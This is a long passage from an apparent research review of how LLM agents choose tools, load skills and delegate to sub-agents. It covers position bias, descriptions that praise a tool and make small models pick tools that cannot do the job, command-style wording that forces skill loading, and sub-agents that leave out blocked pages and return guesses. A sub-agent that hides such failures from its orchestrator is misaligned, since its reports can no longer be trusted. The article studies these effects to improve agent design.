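The position-bias score can be read as the share of choices that would have to move for every position to be chosen equally often. It is 0 when the split is already even and, with five tools, 0.8 when the model always picks the same position. Average scores for the seven models ranged from 0.17 for Qwen3 235B to 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Order mattered most in groups where the model had no strong preference for a particular service.

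The direction of the bias is less predictable than its size. With identical descriptions, Wang found that the first-listed tool's share was 72 percentage points higher than the second's for both GPT-5.4 nano and mini. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time in the exploratory experiment, while it nearly always chose the first in Li and colleagues' order task when the names differed. The studies used different tasks and descriptions, so the direction probably depends on the set-up as well as the model. Putting a favoured tool first therefore doesn't reliably promote it, and anyone comparing two descriptions needs to test them in both orders.

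### Preferring a tool and choosing the wrong one

If two tools do exactly the same thing, such as two `send_email` tools, a preference for either doesn't harm the user. Most of the effects that Li and colleagues measured are of this kind, since every candidate in their main experiments could carry out the request. These effects matter to a developer who wants calls to reach a specific tool, and they can matter to a user if the tools differ in ways that the metadata doesn't mention. Blankenstein and colleagues point out that a model may keep choosing a slow or unreliable service over equally suitable alternatives.

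Choosing a tool that can't do the job is a more serious failure. Li and colleagues tested for this by adding an optional `cc` field to one of two email tools. When the request didn't mention copying anyone in, the models mostly called whichever tool was listed first. When the request asked for a copy to go to a second address, which only the tool with the `cc` field could do, all five models chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second.

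This is good evidence that sensitivity to wording need not lead to wrong choices, but the result depended on the rest of the schema being clear. When the tool with the `cc` field also used `recipient_id` instead of `to`, Gemini and Qwen still chose it every time, but GPT, Claude and DeepSeek did so in only 53% to 67% of trials. In the rest, they called the tool that could not send the copy, so the misleading parameter name, previously a harmless disadvantage, now caused failures.

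Wang found a similar boundary for praise. When a tool covered the wrong region or language for the request, neither nano nor mini ever chose it, with or without praise. But when a tool's numerical limit was too small for the request, praise raised how often nano chose it from 16% to 51%, and how often mini did from 0% to 21%.

Mistakes were most frequent when the comparison required converting units. For a request involving a 300 MB file, Nano could choose a tool with a 5 MB limit or one with a 2 GB limit. It picked the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with praise. For an email to 120 people, where the limits were 3 and 500 recipients, it never picked the tool with the lower limit without praise, but picked it 20% of the time with praise. Six applications are too few to establish that the units caused the difference, but stating limits in the units that users normally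 mention would be an easy precaution.

The layout of the description also mattered. When the description included praise and gave the numeric limits in prose, nano chose the capable tool in 49% of trials. When Wang removed the praise, the rate rose to 84%. Moving the limits into labelled fields but keeping the praise raised it to 75%, and making both changes raised it to 88%. Most of the problem therefore came from the praise, and the labelled fields helped mainly by reducing its influence.

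Nano is a small model, and mini made fewer of these mistakes. Blankenstein and colleagues also found less bias in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may compare numbers more carefully. A stronger model would still have to guess what `recipient_id` means if nothing explained it. Guessing could be harder for skills, since an agent normally has only the skill's name and description.

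## How often do agents load a skill that fits the task?

Published figures for how often agents open a suitable skill range from 7% to 100%. The spread comes partly from the models and partly from differences in the tests. Some researchers count any skill the agent opens, while others count only the right one. Some set tasks that the agent could do well enough without a skill.

### Reminders and commands

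Some Claude Code users ran their own tests after finding that the agent often did a task without opening the relevant skill. Spence's *How to Make Claude Code Skills Activate Reliably* reports more than 200 runs with four skills for SvelteKit, a framework for building websites. A script sent five requests ten times each to Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model that now has a successor, and repeated the set with different hooks, which add text to every request before the model reads it. The model still decides whether to open a skill.

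The simplest hook added an instruction to use a skill if the request matched the skill's keywords. A stronger one added an instruction to write yes or no for every skill, with a reason, and to open the chosen skills before starting work. A third used a separate model call to pick the skills in advance. A run counted as a success only if the agent opened every skill Spence expected.

| Request | Skills expected | Simple reminder | Separate model call | Yes or no for every skill |
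|---|---|---|---|---|
| New page with a form | 3 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Page that loads data | 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Form handling on the server | 2 | 10% | 100% | 40% |
| Remote functions | 1 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Svelte 5 runes | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 40% | 80% | 84% |

Spence gives the simple reminder's success rate as 50% in an earlier post and 20% in the summary of these tests, but the individual results average 40%. The difference between 80% and 84% is two runs out of 50, which is too small to mean anything. Spence gives no result for the skills without a hook, so the tests don't show how well the descriptions worked alone.

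Thirteen of the 15 results were at most 10% or at least 90%, so the averages mostly reflect which requests Spence happened to choose. With the simple reminder, the two requests that worked shared words with the names of their skills, `sveltekit-remote-functions` and `svelte5-runes`. The request for a page that loads data needed `sveltekit-data-flow`, and the agent never opened it. The reminder mentioned keywords, so the model may have followed it literally.

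A larger test, with 650 runs in Claude Code, changed the descriptions instead. Its figures are weakly sourced because they come from *Why Claude Code Skills Fail to Activate*, a condensed repost by AI Waka that doesn't name the model. When descriptions began with "Use when", the agent opened the skill 77% of the time on average, and adding more trigger keywords made little difference. When descriptions commanded the agent to always invoke the skill and not do the work directly, it opened the skill every time. The repost also gives a starker contrast of 37% against 100%, but the 37% is the worst result for the passive "Use when" wording, in a condition that also included a hook.

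The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the test allowed the agent only the tool for opening skills. The agent couldn't start editing files, as agents usually do when they pass over a skill. The repost also mentions no requests that didn't call for a skill, so the test could not have detected any false triggers caused by "ALWAYS invoke". Hooks lowered the rate for passive descriptions in this test, whereas Spence's stronger hooks did much better than the simple one, so a developer can't assume that adding a reminder will help.

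### The descriptions that authors write

Many skills give the agent much less information than either test did. *SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 55,315 skills from public GitHub repositories and found that 26.4% had no description and 44.1%, including those, had one of fewer than 20 tokens. An agent would have to choose such a skill largely by its name. "Request header reading" might be clear enough, but many names are less informative. These figures don't show how many of the skills anyone uses, and some may be abandoned experiments.

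Gao and colleagues also installed 600 skills in Claude Code, most of them from developer forums and other community sources, and sent the agent requests that each skill should handle. No request triggered 64 of the skills, even with their original descriptions. They interpret this as a sign that the model no longer needs those skills, which is plausible, but poor descriptions could produce the same result. The other 536 skills, or 89%, opened for at least one request, which is a much easier standard than opening reliably. As Lee and colleagues point out, the study didn't report repeated trials under identical conditions, so chance may have decided some borderline cases.

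The study mainly aimed to shorten skill descriptions, but it also showed that success in a simulated test may not carry over to a real agent. In the simulation, a model received a request and six skills to choose from, including four similar ones and an invented lookalike. Software removed every clause the model didn't need to choose correctly. When Gao and colleagues then tried the shortened descriptions in Claude Code, only 252 of the 536 skills still opened for every request that had worked before. The other 284 needed some clauses restored, or the whole original description.

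The simulation used DeepSeek-R1, so part of the difference may come from the change of model, and some failures were probably random. The tasks also differ, because the model in the simulation only had to say which skill fitted the request. An agent working on a task can recognise the right skill and still continue without loading it.

Descriptions also rarely say when a skill does not apply. For the header skill, such an exclusion might be "do not use for questions about what headers are". *SkillAxe* scores how clearly a description separates cases where the skill applies from cases where it doesn't. The average for 186 human-written skills was 0.006, because hardly any contained an exclusion. Skills written by a language model were little better, since 19 of 22 had none. After SkillAxe's revisions, which added exclusions, the average score was 0.338. Exclusions could prevent false triggers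 on near-misses, but the scores don't measure how many false triggers occur because exclusions are missing.

*SkillAxe* also reports how often Microsoft's Excel Copilot, running on Claude Opus 4.5, loaded skills from a library while working on spreadsheets. It loaded skills for 20.0% of requests when the library held 69 unrevised skills and 35.8% when it held 22 revised ones. The smaller library also had better descriptions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of library size from that of description quality. These percentages also don't measure how often Copilot loaded a skill when one fit the task, since some requests may have had no suitable skill.

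Both libraries raised the number of test tasks that the agent completed from 8 to 26 out of 50. If it opened a skill on only 20% of those tasks, or ten, at least eight of the 18 extra successes came without one. The names and descriptions may have been useful hints in themselves. (The activation rates may come from a larger set of requests, because 35.8% of 50 isn't a whole number.)

### When the right skill is on the list

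To measure how often agents load a suitable skill, researchers need tasks known to have one. In *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (April 2026), Su, Long and colleagues prepared 5,400 such tasks from six existing benchmarks, including theorem problems, medical calculations and programming exercises. They wrote 636 matching skills and mixed them with 25,626 others from the web. For each task, a keyword search produced a list of 50 candidates. The model saw their names and descriptions and could open a skill or answer directly.

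The list contained a matching skill for 4,520 tasks. The table's last column combines results that Su and colleagues report separately for tasks the model could solve unaided and tasks it couldn't.

| Model | Opened any skill when a match was listed | Opened any skill when no match was listed | Opened a matching skill when one was listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
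| Qwen3 235B | 57.8% | 35.3% | 46.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 43.5% | 8.2% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | 3.6% | 34.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 30.4% | 17.3% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.8% | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 21.2% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.4% | 14.5% | 7.3% |

Most of the smaller models opened skills about as often whether or not the list contained a useful one. Llama 3.3 70B opened them slightly less often when there was a match. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 were much more selective: their rates of opening skills were 33 and 35 points higher, respectively, when there was a match.

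The two groups contain different tasks, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of relevance. The keyword search often missed the right skill for logic problems, and GPT-5.4 opened a skill for only 0.4% of these problems. The search did much better on medical calculations, where GPT-5.4 opened a skill 74.7% of the time. Some of GPT-5.4's apparent selectivity may therefore come from differences in how it treats the two subjects, rather than from whether the skill fits.

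The last column is more informative about missed triggers. When the list included a matching skill, GPT-5.4 opened nothing on 63% of tasks. On the rest, it opened a matching skill about 95% of the time. Its main problem was therefore failing to open a skill, rather than choosing the wrong one.

Su and colleagues checked whether models skip only the skills they don't need by also giving each model the tasks without skills. GPT-5.4 opened a skill for 40.2% of the tasks it couldn't solve unaided and 34.4% of those it could, so it often opened no skill when it most needed help. In another comparison, six open models had to select one skill from the list instead of deciding whether to open any. All six had higher average scores when they had to choose, by between 0.7 and 10.7 points, which suggests that leaving skills closed had lowered their scores.

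### Tests in which agents usually open a skill

Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates in *Learning by Doing*, a November study of a service sold by their employer, Zep AI. The service turned Claude Opus 5.5's successful runs on banking, programming and office tasks into skills. Three cheaper models, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then attempted the same tasks. Across 26 combinations of model, reasoning effort and benchmark, totalling nearly 24,000 episodes, these models opened at least one skill in 93% to 100% of episodes.

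The set-up made this result more likely in several ways. The skills came from the same tasks that the models then had to do, so many fitted unusually well. In the banking tasks, some necessary tools had numbers in their names that the agent couldn't guess, and the skills contained those names. The harness was also simple, with only the benchmark's own tools, a tool for reading skills and a way to finish.

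Chalef and colleagues counted any skill the agent opened, whether or not it matched the task. On the office benchmark, Opus 5.5 had failed 295 of the 625 tasks, so no skill came from a successful run of those tasks. In every combination, the agent opened a skill in at least 93.3% of episodes. Even if all the episodes without one were on those 295 tasks, the agent still opened a skill in at least 85% of the episodes on them. Skills from related tasks may have helped there, since success rates rose by 2.0 to 5.6 points. But the rates of opening skills were high partly because these models readily opened almost any skill.

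In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that agents often opened the skills provided. Their benchmark has 87 tasks, nearly all of which would take a specialist more than an hour. Each task comes with its own folder of expert-written skills, and the instructions never name a skill. Li and colleagues ran each task three times in 18 combinations of model and harness, and measured the share of runs in which the agent opened at least one of the task's skills. The share was 57.9% in one combination and 99.2% in another. They conclude that finding skills is usually not the bottleneck. That is reasonable when every skill in the folder is there to help with the task, but it doesn't show that agents would find the same skills in a collection that also included unrelated ones.

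The next table compares the main results.

| Test | Date | Model and harness | Runs | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spence, simple reminder | Undated | Haiku 4.5, Claude Code hooks | 50 | Every expected skill | 40% |
| Spence, yes or no for every skill | Undated | Haiku 4.5, Claude Code hooks | 50 | Every expected skill | 84% |
| AI Waka, "Use when" descriptions | Undated | Unnamed model, Claude Code | Part of 650 | The intended skill | 77% |
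| AI Waka, commands | Undated | Unnamed model, Claude Code | Part of 650 | The intended skill | 100% |
| *SkillAxe* | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, Excel Copilot | 50 test tasks | Any skill | 20% and 36% |
| Su and colleagues | April 2026 | GPT-5.4, researchers' own set-up | 4,520 | A matching skill | 35% |
| Su and colleagues | April 2026 | Llama 3.3 70B, researchers' own set-up | 4,520 | A matching skill | 7% |
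| Li and colleagues, SkillsBench | 2026 | 18 combinations, four harnesses | Mostly 261 each | Any skill supplied for the task | 58% in one, 99% in another |
| Chalef and colleagues | November 2026 | Three models, researchers' own harness | 388 to 1,875 per combination | Any skill | 93% to 100% |

Agents load a fitting skill most often when the tasks are long and difficult and most of the available skills are relevant. The rate is lowest in Su and colleagues' test, where the model could answer immediately and most of the 50 candidate skills were irrelevant. Chalef and colleagues also used newer models, which may load skills more readily. No study in the table ran the same models in both kinds of set-up, so it is unclear how much each factor contributes.

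Agents probably load the skill less often for the header task than for the banking tasks, because they can do the header task without it but need names that the banking skill holds.

### Crowded lists

Every skill an agent can choose takes up space in its context. In Chalef and colleagues' programming tasks, a list of 62 skills added about 2,300 tokens to every model query, or about 37 per skill. Gao and colleagues found an average of about 48 tokens per description in a curated marketplace. At that length, about 4,200 descriptions would fill a 200,000-token context. Li and colleagues counted about two million public skills, far too many for an agent to hold all their descriptions in its context.

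Most projects are far below this limit. Lee and colleagues cite data on GitHub projects with 1,000 to 9,000 stars and more than one skill, where the median number of skills is four. With so few skills, shortening descriptions saves little space and may cause missed triggers, as in Gao and colleagues' test.

Choosing a skill can become harder well before the context is full. *The Router Within* (2026) cites evidence that a model's accuracy falls logarithmically as the list of skills grows, so each doubling of the list lowers accuracy by about the same number of percentage points.

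*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on SkillsBench tasks with pools of 5 to 100 skills that always included the right ones. The agents were Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's coding agent Gemini CLI and GPT-5.4 in Codex. As the pool grew, the share of opened skills that were right for the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. With 100 skills, the agents still opened between 54% and 74% of the right ones, depending on the agent and the other skills in the pool.

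Crowding therefore caused many false triggers and some missed ones. If an agent opens all 100 skills in a pool and two are right, only 2% of the skills it opened are right, so the agents may have been reading large parts of the pool. Their success rate on the tasks did not fall, going from 36.4% with five skills to 39.3% with 100. Jiang and colleagues suggest that related skills can help even when they aren't the ones intended.

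Similar skills reduced accuracy more than a larger pool did. In a separate test, the agents only had to name the useful skills, not do the task. With a pool of five, 78% of their choices were right when the other skills were random and 53% when they were similar to the right one. With a pool of 100 random skills, 70% were right. A developer with several overlapping skills may gain more from merging them or making them more distinct than from deleting unrelated ones.

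For very large collections, software can search for candidates and show the agent only a few. *SkillRouter* (2026) tests this approach on about 80,000 skills. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 37 to 44 percentage points when the search systems could see only the skills' names and descriptions, not their bodies. The systems evidently relied on details that the descriptions left out. An agent choosing a skill also lacks those details, although this experiment tested search systems and not agents.

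Stronger models can do some of this searching themselves. *SkillsVote* (2026) used the same collection and found that GPT-5.5 beat SkillRouter's method by 16 points at getting all of a task's skills into the first ten results. GPT-5.4 mini did well with smaller collections, but its performance dropped sharply at 50,000 skills. These scores measure whether the right skills are retrieved, but Su and colleagues found that a model may still not load them.

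### After the skill has loaded

Jiang and colleagues also examined 528 runs in which agents had skills available, using GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI. A language model classified each run by its main outcome, which in 10.0% of runs was that the agent misapplied or ignored the skill's guidance. Often the guidance was sound but the agent followed it mechanically, overlooked a condition or relied on an assumption that no longer held.

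The category includes both using guidance badly and not using it, so the 10.0% doesn't measure how often agents disregard a skill. Some of the skills were also poor by design, because the researchers had produced them from earlier runs with varying proportions of successes and failures, and some came only from failures. Overall, agents with skills succeeded in 61.9% of runs, compared with 59.1% without. The clearest benefit was in setting up the software a task needed, where failures fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%.

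An agent can also follow a skill correctly and still fail the task. In one of Chalef and colleagues' programming scenarios, one version of the task involved songs that the user had "liked and downloaded", and another involved songs "liked or downloaded". The service had merged the two procedures into a skill that kept only one of the rules. Two of the nine combinations of model and reasoning effort did worse on the scenario with skills than without them. A test that checked only whether the agent opened the skill would have counted those runs as successes.

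## What goes wrong when a prompt is meant to hand work to a sub-agent?

To hand work to a sub-agent, the main agent must first decide to delegate, based on the user's phrasing or the sub-agent's description, and then describe the task in a message, based on its own understanding. A skill contains the same instructions every time an agent opens it, but the main agent writes a new task message on every run, so a sub-agent can do the wrong job even when it was the correct one to call and was called at the right time.

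### Choosing a sub-agent by its description

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's choice depends on the user's request, the sub-agents' descriptions and the current context. A developer's own sub-agents also compete with built-in ones, including Explore, which searches code without changing it, and a general-purpose agent for tasks that need both searching and editing. Suppose the owner of the web server defines a sub-agent with the description "Handles server code". A request to find where the server drops the headers fits that sub-agent and Explore equally well, and Claude could also read the file itself.

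Anthropic advises developers to put "use proactively" in a sub-agent's description to encourage Claude to delegate on its own initiative. Its documentation has two sample descriptions of a code reviewer. "Reviews code for quality and best practices" describes only the job, while "Expert code reviewer. Use proactively after code changes" also specifies when to do it, which gives Claude a reason to start a review when the user asked only for the change. Claude still decides whether to delegate, and Anthropic gives no figure for how much the phrase raises the trigger rate. Developers who distribute a sub-agent in a plugin can use `claude plugin eval` to measure how reliably Claude delegates to it. The command runs each test prompt with and without the plugin.

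No wording helps if the harness hasn't given the model a tool for delegating. In the forum thread *Sub-agent task broken in 2.4.22*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that the agent no longer started sub-agents after an update. A reply explained that the harness still added text about delegation to the prompt but no longer attached the tool. Reverting to the previous version fixed the problem.

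### The Opus 5 report

Harness developers also write instructions that users don't normally see, and these can work against a description. Mercer (2026), in *Claude Code Opus 5 Not Using Subagents?*, describes a bug report that a Claude Code user filed on 24 July 2026. The user said that version 2.1.219 added a line to the system prompt for Anthropic's Opus 5 model, telling it not to start sub-agents unless a user asked for one. Mercer presents this as the user's diagnosis, not as a statement by Anthropic, and the report was still open on 31 July. The article is on the blog of Aident, a company that sells software for connecting agents to other services.

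The third-party release notes on Tech Dev Notes describe substantially the same instruction but place it slightly earlier, in version 2.1.215. According to the notes, Claude should start sub-agents only when the user asks for them or names a type, and should not start several because of words such as "thorough" or "multiple angles". Neither account is confirmation from Anthropic.

Anthropic's public advice makes such a line plausible. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* notes that the model delegates more readily than its predecessors and offers developers a sample instruction for limiting this, which includes "do not use subagents to verify or double-check your own work". A developer who adopted it and also installed the reviewer with "Use proactively after code changes" would give the model contradictory orders. If the user's report is right, some Claude Code users had a similar conflict without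 knowing it, because their own descriptions encouraged delegation while a system prompt they hadn't written discouraged it.

### When software chooses the route

A developer can avoid relying on the orchestrator's judgement by having a separate router decide how to handle each task. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared several routers on 26 tasks. For each task, the router chose whether to call a tool, run code, split the task into parts or simply reason about it. In 16 tasks, simple flags matched what the task description asked for, while in the other ten the flags were missing or misleading.

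A router that used keywords and flags got all 16 easy cases right and all ten difficult cases wrong. A router that always picked the same route got 20% of the difficult cases right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every case right. A much simpler program, which used no language model and just compared the words of each description with sample text for the four routes, got all ten difficult cases right but only 88% of the easy ones.

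Chen and colleagues conclude that the keyword router failed because of the signals it used, not because the tasks were hard. They wrote the ten cases to defeat the flags, so the 0% score shows how such a router can fail but not how often it would. A software rule is consistent, but that doesn't help if it responds to the wrong feature of a request. If the web server's harness sent every message containing "server" to the server sub-agent, it would wrongly delegate "explain what a server is" and miss "the headers are getting lost".

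### Scores on delegated tasks

Models differ greatly in how well they get finished work back from sub-agents. *The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026), an October study by the software company Writer, tested six models in Writer's own harness. On delegation tasks, the agent started one or more sub-agents and merged their results. The table compares each model's score on these tasks with its score for using outside tools through MCP.

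| Model | Delegation | Tool use through MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Palmyra X6 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The delegation scores are task-completion rates, not trigger rates. A panel of language models judged whether the agent completed each task. A low score could mean that the orchestrator wrote a poor message, the sub-agent did poor work, or the orchestrator merged the results badly.

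Every model did worse on delegation than on tool use, but the gap was only 2 or 3 points for the two strongest and up to 21 for the others. This suggests that delegation is harder for models than an ordinary tool call. The evidence is thin, because the whole evaluation had only 22 tasks for nine kinds of work, and Ali and colleagues had no scores for the same delegation tasks without sub-agents. Writer's own model scored highest, by 0.01.

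### One agent against an orchestrator

A fairer test gives the same model the same questions with and without sub-agents. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lost in Delegation* with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 30B. Most questions asked for several unrelated facts at once. The four sets of questions covered the release years of five books, the launch years of four products, the economic growth rates of four countries, and the ages at which a year's Nobel laureates in one field received the prize. Some facts dated from before the models' knowledge cutoff, when their training data ends, and others from after it.

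Each model answered questions in four set-ups. In the first it had no tools, and in the second it searched the web itself as a single agent. In the other two it was an orchestrator that couldn't search but could send questions to sub-agents that could. With optional delegation, it was instructed to answer directly if it knew the answer. With forced delegation, it was instructed to send every question to a sub-agent. The sub-agents were separate runs of the same model and returned only their final answers.

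| Set-up | Accuracy before the cutoff | Accuracy after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Delegation lowered scores on newer facts by about ten points, and a shortage of searches does not explain the drop. For a question about five books, the single agent could make ten searches, while the orchestrator could start ten sub-agents with two searches each, or twenty in total.

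The models' results differ widely, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the results after the cutoff for two of the four question sets.

| Model | Books: single | Books: optional | Books: forced | Growth: single | Growth: optional | Growth: forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
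| gpt-oss-120b | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Every model did worse on questions about new books when it delegated. GPT-5 accounted for all of the average loss on questions about economic growth, and the other three models together did about as well with sub-agents as without. There were only 20 questions about new books and 30 about recent growth, so small differences mean little. GPT-5's losses are well outside the margin of error, but Claude's five-point gain on growth is not.

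A difference in wording may explain part of the gap. The single agent's instructions told it to search if it didn't know an answer, while the sub-agents' instructions told them to use their tools "judiciously" and only when unsure, which could have discouraged useful searches. This difference probably doesn't explain GPT-5's results, because when it delegated, its use of search rose most on newer facts.

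Delegation also had little chance of helping with these questions, because a handful of short lookups fits easily in one context. Anthropic recommends sub-agents for side tasks that would fill the main conversation with output. All four models are well behind the current frontier, so the size of the loss may differ in newer models. The examples still show how a message goes wrong.

### The book that became a film

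GPT-5, acting as an orchestrator, had to find the release year of *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett that came out after the model's training data ended. It asked a sub-agent for the release year of "the most notable film or short film" with that exact title. The sub-agent's searches found evidence of the 2026 book three times, but the sub-agent kept looking for a film and guessed 1913, which GPT-5 gave as its answer.

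In another case, GPT-5 gave the sub-agent the wrong question. It had to find the publication year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez, but asked for the release year of the Lord Huron song of the same name. The sub-agent correctly replied 2015.

These mistakes were easier to make because the requests asked for the "release year" of a list of titles without mentioning books, and films and songs also have release years. An orchestrator could see the whole list, while a sub-agent normally received only one title. Naming the medium in the request would probably have prevented many of the errors. But the single agent had the same vague request and got 91% of the new books right with GPT-5, so vagueness did much more harm when the model delegated.

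Stojanovska and colleagues used a language model to find details the orchestrators had added to their messages. When GPT-5 was forced to delegate and specified what kind of work a title was, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% for new ones. As a single agent, GPT-5 also added wrong details to its first searches for new books, though less often, and was right 63% of the time. A single agent can recover from a bad guess because it still has the user's request and can see that the results don't fit, whereas a sub-agent has only the orchestrator's version of the question.

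If orchestrators were told to add nothing, sub-agents would lose useful context. For the book *Sebring*, the orchestrator added the name of the author, Kristen Ashley, which helped the sub-agent find the right work. Cursor's developers face the same trade-off. In the forum post *Orchestrator agent pollutes and overrides prompt context passed to sub-agents*, Nikolay_Kolev complained that the main agent rewrote the task and added unwanted material instead of passing it on cleanly. The agent was following Cursor's own instructions, which, according to a reply, ask for "a highly detailed task description with all necessary context" because the sub-agent can't see the user's message.

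A message can also contain too little information. In a second OrchestraBench experiment, one Claude agent worked through a chain of calculations in which each step needed the previous result. Chen and colleagues altered its prompts to imitate five kinds of fault, including ambiguous delegation, where the agent had to infer the intended operation. With that fault, Sonnet 4.6 reached the right final result in 30% of 30 runs. In a separate comparison of three models, the rates were 33% for Sonnet 4.6, 20% for the smaller Haiku 4.5 and 10% for the larger Opus 4.8. Thirty runs per model are too few to rank them, but there is no sign that the larger model coped better.

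When a tool failed instead, all three models recovered every time by doing the calculation by hand. An agent can see that a tool has failed but may not notice that it has misread an instruction. In seven-step chains, an ambiguous instruction at the start corrupted an average of 3.7 of the five later steps it could affect. A single agent played every role, so the experiment shows how Claude handles an unclear instruction but doesn't measure how often real orchestrators write one.

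When Chen and colleagues presented the same calculations as a loan application passing between four named roles, the recovery rate for ambiguous instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.40. They attribute the rise to the extra context, but with 30 runs in each version, it could easily be due to chance.

### Problems that the orchestrator doesn't find out about

A sub-agent can also leave important information out of its reply. In *Lost in Delegation*, this seems to have contributed to GPT-5's trouble with economic growth. An orchestrator told a sub-agent to get the figure from the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visitors. The sub-agent didn't mention the block in its reply, so the orchestrator sent more requests, which were also blocked.

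Websites refused 13% of the single agents' attempts to open a page, compared with 20% under optional delegation and 17% under forced delegation. On items with a refused page, single agents still answered correctly about 73% of the time, while the delegated set-ups did so just over half the time. The affected items may not have been equally difficult, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the missing information. But a single agent receives the refusal directly, so it can identify the site that blocked it and try another.

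The researchers then told the sub-agents to report any page they couldn't open. GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth figures rose by 8 points to 0.51 when delegation was optional and by 9 points to 0.44 when it was forced. Both scores were still far below the single agent's 0.89. gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell by 8 and 9 points in the same two conditions. With 30 questions, changes of this size could be due to chance.

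A harness can report some failures without relying on the sub-agent's own report. Claude Code, for instance, notifies the orchestrator when a server error ends a sub-agent's run, and marks the output as partial when a sub-agent reaches its turn limit. It gives neither warning when a sub-agent finds a page blocked and then finishes with a guess.

Orchestrators also rejected some correct answers, but at most 0.3% of them. In one case, a sub-agent correctly dated *A Gathering of Shadows* to 2016, but the orchestrator rejected the answer because it put the book's release in 2022. Orchestrators more often sent the same question out again, after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of those about newer ones. This used extra calls but didn't necessarily lead to an error.

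### What forcing delegation fixes

When delegation was optional, the orchestrators answered 21% of items from memory. Their instructions allowed this when they could answer without help, so an answer from memory was a missed trigger only if it was wrong. For example, gpt-oss-120b gave 2021 as the release year of *The Room on Rue Amélie*. With forced delegation, it retrieved the correct year, 2018.

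For facts from before the cutoff, forcing delegation raised average accuracy from 0.74 to 0.77, matching a single agent. For newer facts, it raised accuracy only from 0.64 to 0.66, recovering about 2 of the 11 points lost with optional delegation. Forcing delegation probably closed the gap for older facts because the orchestrators had some information about those subjects and usually described them correctly, so their main mistake had been not delegating. With newer subjects, more questions reached a sub-agent, but the orchestrator still had to describe something it had no information about.

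The study "forced" delegation through a firm instruction in the system prompt, not a rule enforced by software. A software rule would have the same limitation, because it can control whether a sub-agent runs without controlling what message the sub-agent receives. In Claude Code, for example, an @-mention makes a chosen sub-agent run, but Claude still writes the task. The owner of the web server could make the server sub-agent start every time, and it might still receive only "add header support to the server".

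## Why does a clear instruction sometimes fail to produce the action?

An agent can fail to open a skill or call a tool even when a person would find the prompt clear. Evidence supports four explanations. The model may be able to answer without acting. It may detect that it needs a tool and still not call one. Other instructions may conflict with the trigger phrase, or the developer may have written the phrase for a model that behaves differently. Several explanations can apply to the same missed trigger, and a fix for one may not help with another.

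### Acting competes with answering

According to Agent Skills, agents typically consult a skill only when a task needs knowledge or abilities they lack, so a good description matters most for tasks such as using an unfamiliar programming interface or an uncommon file format. A capable coding model can do the header task on the web server unaided, so it may not consult a skill for it.

Whether skipping the skill is a mistake depends on what opening it would have changed. *To Call or Not to Call* separates a model's need for a tool from the tool's utility. A model needs the tool on a task if its score without it falls below an acceptable level. The utility is

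utility = score with a compulsory call − score without the tool.

A tool call can't improve an answer that would already get full marks, so skipping the call is good judgement in that case. If the model would fail without the tool, the call is worth making only if the tool helps.

In one experiment, seven models with access to a web search tool described 500 people, products and other entities taken from real chat logs. A language model checked the claims in each description. The table gives average factuality scores for five of the seven models, with the share of questions on which each model searched in parentheses.

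| Model | No search | Compulsory search | Model's own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

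GPT-5.5 searched almost as often as the best policy would have, but scored no higher than with no search at all, so it must often have searched on the wrong questions. Mistral Small never searched, and scored 13 points lower than when it was forced to. The last column overstates what a model could achieve, because it counts the better of two answers after both have been scored, and some of the differences between those scores are due to luck.

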